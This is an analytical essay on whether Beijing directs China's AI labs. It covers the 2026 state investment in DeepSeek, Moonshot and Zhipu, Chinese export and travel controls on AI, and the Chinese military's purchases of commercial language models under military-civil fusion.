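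Deal counts also measure how often the state takes part, not how much it pays or whether it chose the company. The 140 deals came from what Chen describes as a layered system of national funds, local investment vehicles, state enterprises and privately managed funds. The median Chinese AI deal grew from $4 million in 2020 to $7.4 million in 2026, which could be an early sign of concentration. But the median for semiconductors was about $30 million, so the state's largest investments still seem to be in chips.

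China's model developers are short of money. Zhipu more than doubled its revenue in 2025 but lost almost $700 million. After listing in Hong Kong in January 2026, it said it was looking for partners to share computing power, according to Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama cum să facă*, a Romanian account of New York Times reporting. Chinese AI start-ups raised $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the same period. Bamboo Works, which compares the two totals, warns that they come from datasets with different methods.

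The large companies that might rescue the start-ups are under pressure too. United Daily News reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were all spending more cash than they took in by November 2026. Rhodium expects the revenue of China's AI labs to equal less than 8% of the technology giants' capital spending this year. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026) reports that the credit rating agency Moody's expects free cash flow to fall sharply in both China and the United States, and to turn negative at several Chinese companies. American companies have the same problem, but they have much more revenue and can borrow more easily.

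A government determined to reach AGI first could have dealt with some of these problems cheaply. The national AI fund alone could cover losses like Zhipu's for more than ten years. Instead, Zhipu went to the stock market and asked other companies to share their chips. The state investment in DeepSeek may mean that Beijing is starting to favour some labs over others, but one deal isn't enough to tell.

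Beijing may also be less able to pay than its announced totals suggest. Logan Wright of Rhodium told the New York Times that financial limits could matter more than the chip shortage in the long run. As part of his case, Wright (2026) argues in *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* that the country's financial and fiscal systems are becoming less effective at supporting growth and that policymakers are not fixing them. Many guidance funds also depend on local governments that are already short of cash.

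The lack of concentration is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that Beijing cannot afford a crash programme or that it does not want one. The reason may become clearer in 2027, when Rhodium expects the technology giants' capital spending to pass $193 billion. If the companies can't raise that much, Beijing will have to decide whether to pay for the leading labs' chips itself, and which labs to drop.

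## Are DeepSeek and other private labs arms of the state?

DeepSeek is a good test of how far the Chinese state controls private AI labs. American lawmakers have treated the company as an extension of the Chinese government since early 2025, yet it accepted no outside money until June 2026. State investors then bought stakes, and press reports and company filings show roughly what they got.

The answer depends on what counts as an arm of the state. Every company in China must follow the country's censorship and data laws, so all of them would qualify under a loose definition. Analysts who think Beijing is directing a national push for AGI need a stricter definition, in which officials choose what the labs work on or can overrule a founder who disagrees.

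### A hedge fund's lab

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 after making his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models. High-Flyer funded all of the lab's work before the summer of 2026, according to CIW's newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026).

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It came close to the best American models at a much lower cost. Investors panicked, and global markets fell by $1 trillion, according to *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, later told investors that the sudden fame "was not in our script", according to iFeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese digest of the leaked record of a four-hour meeting.

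### Two readings of R1

On 6 February 2025, members of Congress Darin LaHood and Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that they cited research that had linked DeepSeek's code to the Communist Party and found that it could share user data with China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company.

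The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party followed with a report in April 2025. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* quotes its main findings. The committee said that the app "siphons data back" to China, that the model "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law", and that DeepSeek built it with "stolen U.S. technology".

The findings on data and censorship are plausible. DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it sends chatbot requests and uploaded files to servers in China, and Chinese regulators test every public chatbot for political content. But this shows only that DeepSeek operates under Chinese law, as Chinese companies of every size do.

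The accusation of theft is harder to assess. American officials have since accused DeepSeek and other Chinese start-ups of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing has dismissed the claims. If the officials are right, distillation helps explain how DeepSeek caught up so cheaply. But it would be little evidence that the state directs DeepSeek, because a private company has as much reason to take a shortcut as a state laboratory does.

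The committee's evidence was therefore a fair reason to keep DeepSeek off government computers, and many governments did. At least 17 American states have banned it from official systems. CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reports that in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove it. The order became public in October. The department's reasons were again the servers in China and the chance that Chinese authorities could access the data. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* notes a more serious charge from an unnamed American official, who told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services.

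On the opposing reading, R1 was a private success that the state then embraced. The order of events supports this. In February 2025, after R1 had become famous, China's three state-owned telecoms operators built DeepSeek's models into their services, and the industry ministry praised them for it. The National Supercomputing Platform also adopted the models. Shanghai Daily's *With telecom carriers on board, DeepSeek emerges as national AI powerhouse* concluded that the company seemed to have won national support. Liang also met Xi and Premier Li Qiang in the early months of 2025.

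Businesses and government bodies across China then connected DeepSeek to their systems. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked meeting, calls much of this a fad, although some business customers stayed.

The sequence of events makes it very unlikely that Beijing planned DeepSeek's breakthrough. But a company that starts without the state can later come under its control, and the 2026 financing is the best evidence on whether this has happened to DeepSeek.

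### The first round of outside money

Liang initially planned to raise only a modest amount. In April 2026 the reported figures were at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Competitors were hiring away his researchers, and he needed a formal valuation to give staff share options with a clear price. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's V3 model, had left to lead Xiaomi's AI division, and Guo Daya had gone to ByteDance for much higher pay.

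In May the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was leading talks that would value DeepSeek at about $45 billion (The Decoder, *Deepseek nears $45 billion valuation as China's state chip fund leads round*). If a state fund had taken the largest outside stake in China's best-known lab, that would have been strong evidence of a takeover.

The Big Fund did not lead DeepSeek's funding round. Claims to the contrary date from the talks in May. When the round closed in June, Liang was the largest investor. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang had put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, which ensured that he could keep steering the company towards AGI.

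| Investor | Contribution (billion yuan) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Keeps control |
| Tencent | 10 | No vote, cannot sell for five years |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 | No vote, cannot sell for five years |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | About 3 each | No vote, cannot sell for five years |
| National AI fund | About 1 | Votes, can sell at any time |
| Whole round, including smaller investors | About 51 | |

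The national AI fund was the only outside investor that bought shares in DeepSeek itself. The others put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, so they share in any profits but have no say in the company. The Big Fund supplied most of the national AI fund's capital, so it indirectly provided about 2% of the money in the round.

CIW infers from the vote that Beijing now has a direct say over DeepSeek's research plans, licensing and foreign deals. Reports value the company at 350 billion to 400 billion yuan after the round, so 1 billion yuan would buy about 0.3% of it. Liang controlled about 84%, according to an April registry filing cited by CIW. If votes are proportional to shares, the state fund can ask questions and object, but Liang will win every vote. The fund could do more only if it had a contractual veto, and CIW does not cite one.

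The fund's vote is some evidence of its bargaining power, since Tencent paid ten times as much and accepted terms without one. Either the fund insisted on a vote, or Liang thought it unwise to treat a state investor like the others.

### The second round

By October, DeepSeek was raising money again and had doubled its target from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan. *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (2026), China Money Network's summary of a CNBC report, says the company favoured government and corporate funds and excluded private funds that invest individuals' money.

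The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* put DeepSeek's funding at nearly $16 billion and listed some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, a Chinese-language report from November, gives 105.5 billion yuan, more than a fifth of it from the state, and a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. State investment had therefore risen from about 1 billion yuan in June to more than 21 billion in the autumn.

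This increase is the strongest support in DeepSeek's finances for the view that the state is taking over. But the state investors came in on Liang's terms. He put 31 new investors into another partnership, run by a company he owns 99% of. Most of them have no votes, though national-level funds are again an exception. World Journal reports that there was almost no room to negotiate, that investors received little information, and that some state investors stayed out because of the structure. Those investors would not have had to stay out if they could give Liang orders.

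After the round, Liang's direct and indirect holdings came to about 67.4% of the company, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is just above the two-thirds of votes that Chinese company law requires to merge a company or change its articles. His voting power is greater than his stake because he also runs the new investors' partnership. State investors bought a little over 3% of DeepSeek in the second round, mostly without voting rights.

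Liang has good commercial reasons to want the state's support. He plans to list DeepSeek in Shanghai, possibly in early 2027, which will require regulators' approval. China Mobile, whose investment company was among the largest contributors to the second round, can offer his models to hundreds of millions of customers. Officials were also discussing limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups, so domestic money with official backing was the safest kind to take.

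The financing shows that the government wants a stake in DeepSeek and that the company's founder wants official goodwill, but not that officials choose his research.

### What Liang says he is trying to build

Liang told investors that DeepSeek works on AGI for its own sake and that its consumer and business products are by-products. He expects that a model that can keep learning, as people do, will gradually become able to do everything people can, including developing its own successor. *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says he described computing power as the biggest constraint. The report relied on an account in Yicai, a state-owned news outlet, so the authorities evidently did not mind the public hearing about his ambitions.

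The remarks come from a leaked record, and Liang was trying to raise money from his audience. They are still useful for checking whether the state sets his goals, because his goals differ from the ones Chinese officials have published.

- The State Council's AI Plus programme is about putting AI to use. Liang said he had considered shutting down DeepSeek's consumer products because the lab paid them so little attention, according to ChinaTalk.
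- The 15th Five-Year Plan and the state-backed researchers at BIGAI favour embodied AI. Liang thinks it should come last, after AI has learned to improve itself.
- He also considers world models, which predict how an environment will change, irrelevant to the upper limits of intelligence, and he refuses to work on them.

A lab that took its research programme from the government would probably have more to show for the government's priorities.

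Chips are the exception. Huawei allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and Liang said he bought them mainly to help build up a Chinese supply of hardware. He called ending China's dependence on foreign chips a "historic mission". ChinaTalk's interpretation is that he doesn't want to be an open member of "China, Inc." but has somewhat settled into the role of national champion. Liang also said that DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", presumably ones that American rules bar from China, and so needed Huawei's less than its competitors did.

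The number of chips DeepSeek received doesn't suggest a national project. The larger internet companies received more Huawei chips than DeepSeek did. Liang estimated that he would need 200,000 of these chips to train a model as big as the largest American ones, and DeepSeek was allotted 8% of that. He put its total computing power at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. If he meant H100s, DeepSeek had less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies have acquired since 2022.

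### Moonshot and Zhipu

Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, has more state investors than DeepSeek had after its first funding round. China Daily's *State-backed investors eye nation’s top AI startups* (2026) reports that a Beijing city AI fund, a fund under Shanghai's state-owned Guosheng Group and China Mobile had all invested in Moonshot. The state-owned newspaper saw this as a sign that a "national team" was gathering around a few chosen companies.

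Competition between cities is a simpler explanation for some of the state investment in Moonshot. Two cities' funds bought into the company, and Chinese cities routinely compete for promising firms. The venture arm of Meituan, a food delivery company, led the round, and Alibaba and Tencent were already shareholders. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had sold parts of the company in five earlier rounds and was far less wealthy than Liang, so he was much less able to refuse investors voting rights. If state investors wanted to steer a lab through its shareholders, Moonshot would be easier to steer than DeepSeek.

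Zhipu raised money on the stock market instead. Its private backers include Meituan, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets*. After listing in Hong Kong, it planned a second listing in mainland China. Semafor reported in June that Zhipu would spend the proceeds on pursuing AGI, and that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department. Zhipu's interest in public-sector contracts makes it more dependent on the state as a customer.

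At least three leading labs have founders or managers who want more capable general models, and two of them say openly that they are pursuing AGI. The labs compete for the same researchers and chips. Liang told his investors that China had too many companies building foundation models and that their number was bound to shrink, though no government order had reduced it when he spoke.

The Chinese government defends these companies abroad. After American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), but also argued that distillation was common in both countries. This is weak evidence that the state directs Moonshot, because governments often defend their exporters against sanctions.

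### The controls of 2026

Beijing has much more power over the labs through its regulators than through its shareholdings. Liang can outvote every other investor in DeepSeek, but he can't overrule an official who forbids one of his engineers to travel. In 2026 the government used its regulatory power over private AI companies in several new ways.

| Measure | When it became public | What it restricts | Status |
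|---|---|---|---|
| Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus | April | Sale of a Chinese-founded start-up to an American company | Issued |
| Travel approval | May | Foreign trips by AI staff whom officials consider important | In use, extent unclear |
| Limits on American investment | May | American money in sensitive technology firms | Extent unclear |
| Rules on overseas deals | June | Deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security | Issued |
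| Export controls on AI | October | Transfer abroad of the strongest models and related technology | Draft, with registration already compulsory |

The first case was Manus, which makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The company started in China and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, the state planning agency led a security review, and in April 2026 the agency ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. During the investigation, the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomberg cites in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. They also investigated other start-ups that had moved abroad. Founders can no longer assume that registering a company in Singapore puts it out of Beijing's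 reach.

The state also tightened travel rules in the same period. It has long restricted trips by nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned firms, and it now requires some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers only had to report their plans. Officials decide who needs approval based on how important a person is to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

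In early summer, the Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models, including unreleased ones. According to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who could fund start-ups. Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against China.

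The talks led to a draft, published on 16 October, in which the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any of three conditions.

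1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No Chinese model released by October had come near this, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, among them Kimi K3, and none of them was DeepSeek's.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some similar measure. Since rankings differ, officials could apply this to a great many models.

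Bloomberg gives a narrower account in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), reporting that the rule on size and ranking would cover only models trained on "important data", a category that Chinese regulators define broadly. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), some exports would be illegal altogether, including models trained on the state's "core data" and AI agents used in defence or core government systems.

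The rules would exempt technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. A company would count as an exporter if it ran a controlled model in a foreign data centre or passed into foreign ownership. The ownership provision would codify the Manus decision. The list was still a proposal in early December, but since October companies have had to register any export of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry in advance.

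### Mobilisation or protection

The controls can be read as preparation for a state-led push. They keep people, companies and models in the country and make it harder for American money to get in. The government selects AI staff for travel restrictions by their value to the nation, as it does nuclear scientists. A founder who cannot travel freely, sell to a foreign buyer or raise money from Americans has to rely on domestic partners, many of them state-owned. That would make it much easier for the state to give him orders later. State investors were also buying into DeepSeek and Moonshot in the same months, which fits this reading.

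The other reading is that Beijing is trying not to lose technology it has only recently come to value. Every measure restricts something that might cross the border, and none tells a lab what to build. Most followed a specific scare, such as the sale of Manus or the release of Mythos. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the party-owned Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that the country used to import technology, now exports it too, and has to update its rules to stop core technology leaking out. They were defending official policy, but their explanation could still be right. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI* relays in Chinese a similar view from Bloomberg, that Beijing now treats the leading labs as it once treated steel mills and shipyards, as national assets to nurture, protect and turn into exporters.

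Parts of the October draft also follow American rules closely. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that in January 2025 the Biden administration published controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes an earlier draft of that rule, which targeted models trained with 10²⁶ calculations on the grounds that they could help people build weapons or carry out advanced military and intelligence work. The Chinese ministry chose the same number and said it had consulted international practice. It also gave a similar reason, that criminals or hostile groups might use the models to attack critical infrastructure.

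Washington never enforced its own rule and formally cancelled it in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But in June 2026 it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models. Chinese officials who wanted to protect their own technology had recent American examples to copy.

The strongest argument for the protection reading is how the October draft treats the other industries it covers, biomedicine and solar power. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer judge in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) that solar would face the strictest controls of the three, because the rules could cover its production equipment and offer it none of the exemptions that AI gets. A government that regarded AI as its atomic bomb would be unlikely to control solar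 technology more strictly.

The controls also slow the labs down. Travel limits make it harder to recruit researchers who want an international career, and some researchers may leave China earlier to avoid them. Licences could delay the foreign sales that account for much of the labs' growth. A government in a hurry to reach AGI might accept these drawbacks for the sake of secrecy, but it would then presumably not have exempted published models.

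Protection better explains what Beijing has done so far. But the controls are only weak evidence either way, because a government preparing a push for AGI would want nearly all the same ones. Whatever officials intended, the controls have given them more power over the labs than they had in 2025.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Research goals set by the state would be the clearest sign of mobilisation. The pressure on Chinese companies to match Mythos is a partial example, but it concerned a single cyber capability. A standing list of technical targets for several labs, with deadlines and an official in charge, would be stronger evidence. At DeepSeek, the sign would be Liang giving up a position he has defended, for example by starting large projects on world models or robots because the ministries favour them.

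Merging the labs' computing power would be nearly as strong a sign of state control. At present each company secures its own. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) cites earlier reports that DeepSeek is building its own large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Liang told investors that he would ideally spend the money he raised on chips within six months. He wouldn't need to buy them if the state were giving the country's best chips to a chosen team.

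A rule that the US Commerce Department released in November 2026 may soon test this. It requires chip exporters to get a licence before supplying any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100s. If Chinese labs lose the foreign chips they rent for their most advanced training, Beijing will have to decide whether to let them compete for chips at home or to ration those chips itself. Rationing them in favour of frontier training would be strong evidence of a push.

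Another indicator is whether researchers can change jobs. Unlike the scientists of the bomb programme, DeepSeek's researchers have been able to leave for competitors, and the travel rules do not stop them from changing employers within China. If officials moved people between labs, or forbade companies to poach from a favoured one, the system would be closer to the bomb programme.

Some events that will attract attention would be much weaker evidence. Chinese labs may stop publishing their best models, but that would fit either reading, since the American companies already keep theirs closed and the US government has tried to control exports of the weights. The number of labs may also fall, as Liang expects, because several lose money. A merger would be evidence of mobilisation only if officials had arranged it against the companies' wishes.

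DeepSeek's stock market listing could clarify how much power the state's vote carries. A company that sells shares to the public in Shanghai has to disclose its main shareholders and any special rights they hold. If the national AI fund has a veto over research plans or model releases, the prospectus is the most likely place for it to appear.

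## What military-civil fusion gives the Chinese military

The Chinese military can download DeepSeek's models like anyone else, so it doesn't need shares in the company to use them. Many American officials think the relationship between the military and the labs goes much further, and that the policy of military-civil fusion puts every Chinese advance in AI at the armed forces' disposal. If they are right, a private lab adds to China's military power even if its founder doesn't intend it to.

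### From Deng to Xi

Chinese leaders have tried to bring the civilian and defence sectors closer together since the 1970s. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, hoping to help the economy and make them more efficient. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), dates the present policy to 2007, under Hu Jintao.

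Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. Two years later he took charge of the main body that carries it out, the Central Commission for Integrated Civil-Military Development, according to the Pentagon's 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*. Deng mainly wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy, whereas Xi wants technology to move in both directions.

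The policy extends beyond AI to space, biology, energy and the deep sea, and Emily Weinstein (2021), then at CSET, described it to the USCC as "a holistic approach to national development". Chinese officials have used the term less in public in recent years. McFaul and colleagues don't know why, but they think its goals haven't changed. Pentagon analysts say that fusion is now part of a broader plan for an "integrated national strategic system", and that in July 2024 party leaders called for more reforms to defence science and industry.

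### How fusion works

Pentagon analysts list five main ways the Chinese military gets help from civilian AI researchers: conferences, research funding programmes, industry associations, state key laboratories and industrial parks. Universities also sign agreements with arms makers. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has signed with the state's main aircraft and shipbuilding groups, and Tsinghua University with two state aerospace groups. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a founder of the Wuhan AI platform that Hannas and colleagues studied, holds patents on drone swarms and air combat algorithms.

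Procurement reform is meant to bring in private companies. The military used to buy its major weapons from a few state-owned groups, usually without competition. Since 2013 the government has changed the rules to let other firms bid for more military contracts. Even a small public contract can be worth winning because it can lead to invitation-only work, often at better margins. Registered suppliers also qualify for subsidies.

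Fusion also extends to technical standards. China's Standardisation Law, revised in 2017, commits the state to making military and civilian standards more compatible. A part built to a common standard can go into a civilian truck or a military one without a redesign.

### What the law can compel

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, said in 2026 that Chinese AI companies were "beholden to Chinese law" and could give American customers' data to Beijing. He was announcing an inquiry into Airbnb and other American users of Chinese models, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*.

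Chinese law lets the state demand help from companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has declared a mobilisation.

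None of these laws puts a general duty on AI labs to work for the army in peacetime. But a lab would find it hard to refuse an informal request, because it needs the state's permission to release its products.

Moolenaar's Airbnb example is weaker than his legal point. Airbnb told investigators that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. If so, Alibaba receives no customer data from Airbnb to hand over.

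### Whether the two sectors have really joined

Officials who think fusion works well note that the same language model can serve civilian and military users. Pentagon analysts write that such models can help with code for cyber operations, answer officers' questions and tailor propaganda to its audience. They also say that the military uses fusion to ensure "robust, continuous support" from companies and universities. Alexander Farrow, an American air force captain, argues in *Modernization and the Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that the policy lets Beijing turn investment in civilian technology into military power quickly and efficiently. The House Select Committee on China writes in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that Beijing wants its own chips and models partly "to strengthen its military".

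The best-known sceptical case is *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It describes fusion as a drive to break down barriers between the civilian economy and the defence industry, which would be unnecessary if companies already passed everything useful to the army. On this reading, the policy documents that alarm Washington partly list what Beijing has not yet managed to do.

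In a commentary for Defense One (2021), Kania and Laskai called American concerns about fusion legitimate and said that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But they argued that the first Trump administration had exaggerated the threat. It had tried to ban TikTok partly for taking an active part in fusion, though it could produce little evidence of harm to national security. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told the USCC that the policy was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with the United States and then surpass it.

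The Pentagon's own report supports the sceptics on some points. It describes a defence sector dominated by state-owned companies, with little incentive to cut costs or become more efficient. Chinese manufacturers advertised many AI-enabled weapons in 2024, but Pentagon analysts judged the AI features to be either aspirations or "modest" capabilities for narrow tasks. Most unmanned systems still needed people to set their targets beforehand, steer them remotely or give them a lot of instructions.

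The two sides disagree mainly about how long a civilian advance takes to reach the armed forces. For a jet engine, the delay can be many years. Open-weight models have shortened the delay considerably since Kania and Laskai wrote, because an officer can get the newest one within hours of its release. Making a model work inside a command system takes much longer, and the barriers Kania and Laskai described still matter there.

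### What 2,857 procurement notices show

The CSET study gives the best public data on who sells AI to the Chinese military. McFaul and colleagues collected contract award notices that the military published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find those related to AI, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly, including language models, drones, virtual reality, logistics systems and smart manufacturing.

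They found 2,857 notices and 1,560 winning organisations. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, they looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. They sorted these into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
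|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the study's data on contract value. By these numbers, nontraditional vendors won almost half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money, while state-owned companies won over 60% of the money. The biggest state-owned company, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor won 20 or more.

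That vendor was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech recognition company iFlytek. Its military contracts included a translation system and decision-support software. The parent company had earlier helped the Chinese government build mass surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet.

The drone maker Sichuan Tengden also shows how loosely the word "civilian" can apply. McFaul and colleagues present it as an example of what Beijing wants from fusion, because it sold the military a complete combat drone, which private companies had almost never done. The Rocket Force has flown the drone on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. But Tengden's founder came from a state institute that designs fighter aircraft, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company. Its success shows that the defence sector can create new companies, but it is weaker evidence that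 the military can make use of an ordinary technology start-up.

The universities are better evidence that civilian institutions do military work. Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets to test drones' AI. East China Normal University, which ASPI's tracker of Chinese universities rates as low risk, won five. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 22 had a medium or low rating or did not appear in the tracker. A foreign university that relied on such a list to choose its Chinese partners could easily overlook their military work.

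McFaul and colleagues acknowledge limits in their data. They had no classified contracts, some notices from early 2023 were missing, and more than a quarter of the notices gave no contract value. Companies reported their own ownership, so some "nontraditional" vendors probably have undisclosed state ties. All three groups won a little over 60% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, but this may not show that competition was fair, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. A small firm that regularly came fifth would not appear among the losers.

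The notices with a stated value add up to $535.5 million over two years. The Pentagon estimates that China spent at least $304 billion on defence in 2024 alone, so these contracts come to less than 0.1% of military spending over the two years. Either the Chinese military was still buying little AI or, more likely, most of its purchases do not appear in public notices.

The military published 1,249 notices between May and December 2024, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023.

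### Orders for DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM

Newer records name specific language models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China examined some of them for a joint report in November 2026. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, describes five.

| Date | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | An assistant for a military office network that staff could adapt |
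| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax's models | Tools for writing software and building agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range where personnel practise cyberattacks |

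The committees therefore have good evidence that the Chinese military wants the country's commercial models, including for offensive cyber training, but they did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The Pentagon reports that by 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese state had used AI to study target networks, try to trick people and refine their commands.

Civilian progress reaches the military fastest in cyber operations. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committees, someone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could remove the model's safeguards. A military cyber unit could use the model and remove its safeguards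 without Zhipu's cooperation.

The Chinese military could be using open Chinese AI models without paying their developers or signing an agreement with them, as others can. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the committees cite. The American coding company Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one.

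The Chinese military also uses American models. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. This doesn't show that OpenAI works for the Chinese army, and the military's use of DeepSeek is equally poor evidence that DeepSeek does.

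### Zhipu and the American blacklists

The committees' most important finding is that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the military's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and the company, but don't say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have been commissioning a hacking tool, buying an office assistant or warning Zhipu about its own security, all of which would involve direct contact with the company, unlike a download.

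The US Commerce Department had already put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names, in January 2025, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military through AI research. The department had listed iFlytek in 2019, and has since added several of the state institutes in the CSET data. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of what it considers Chinese military companies, and added Tencent and the battery maker CATL in January 2025. Both companies disputed the decision. They later became two of DeepSeek's largest outside investors.

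These listings are evidence of what American officials believe, and the officials may have intelligence they can't publish. The listings are less useful to outside analysts because they seldom include enough detail to check. They are also far from complete. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in their data faced no American sanctions.

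There is less public evidence about DeepSeek, and the main allegation against it is still an unnamed American official's claim in 2025 that it was helping the Chinese military.

### From buying AI to a military AGI programme

The Chinese military buys commercial AI. There is less evidence that civilian labs work for it, and less still that the whole AI drive is a military programme to build AGI, but American commentators often move from the first claim to the second and then to the third.

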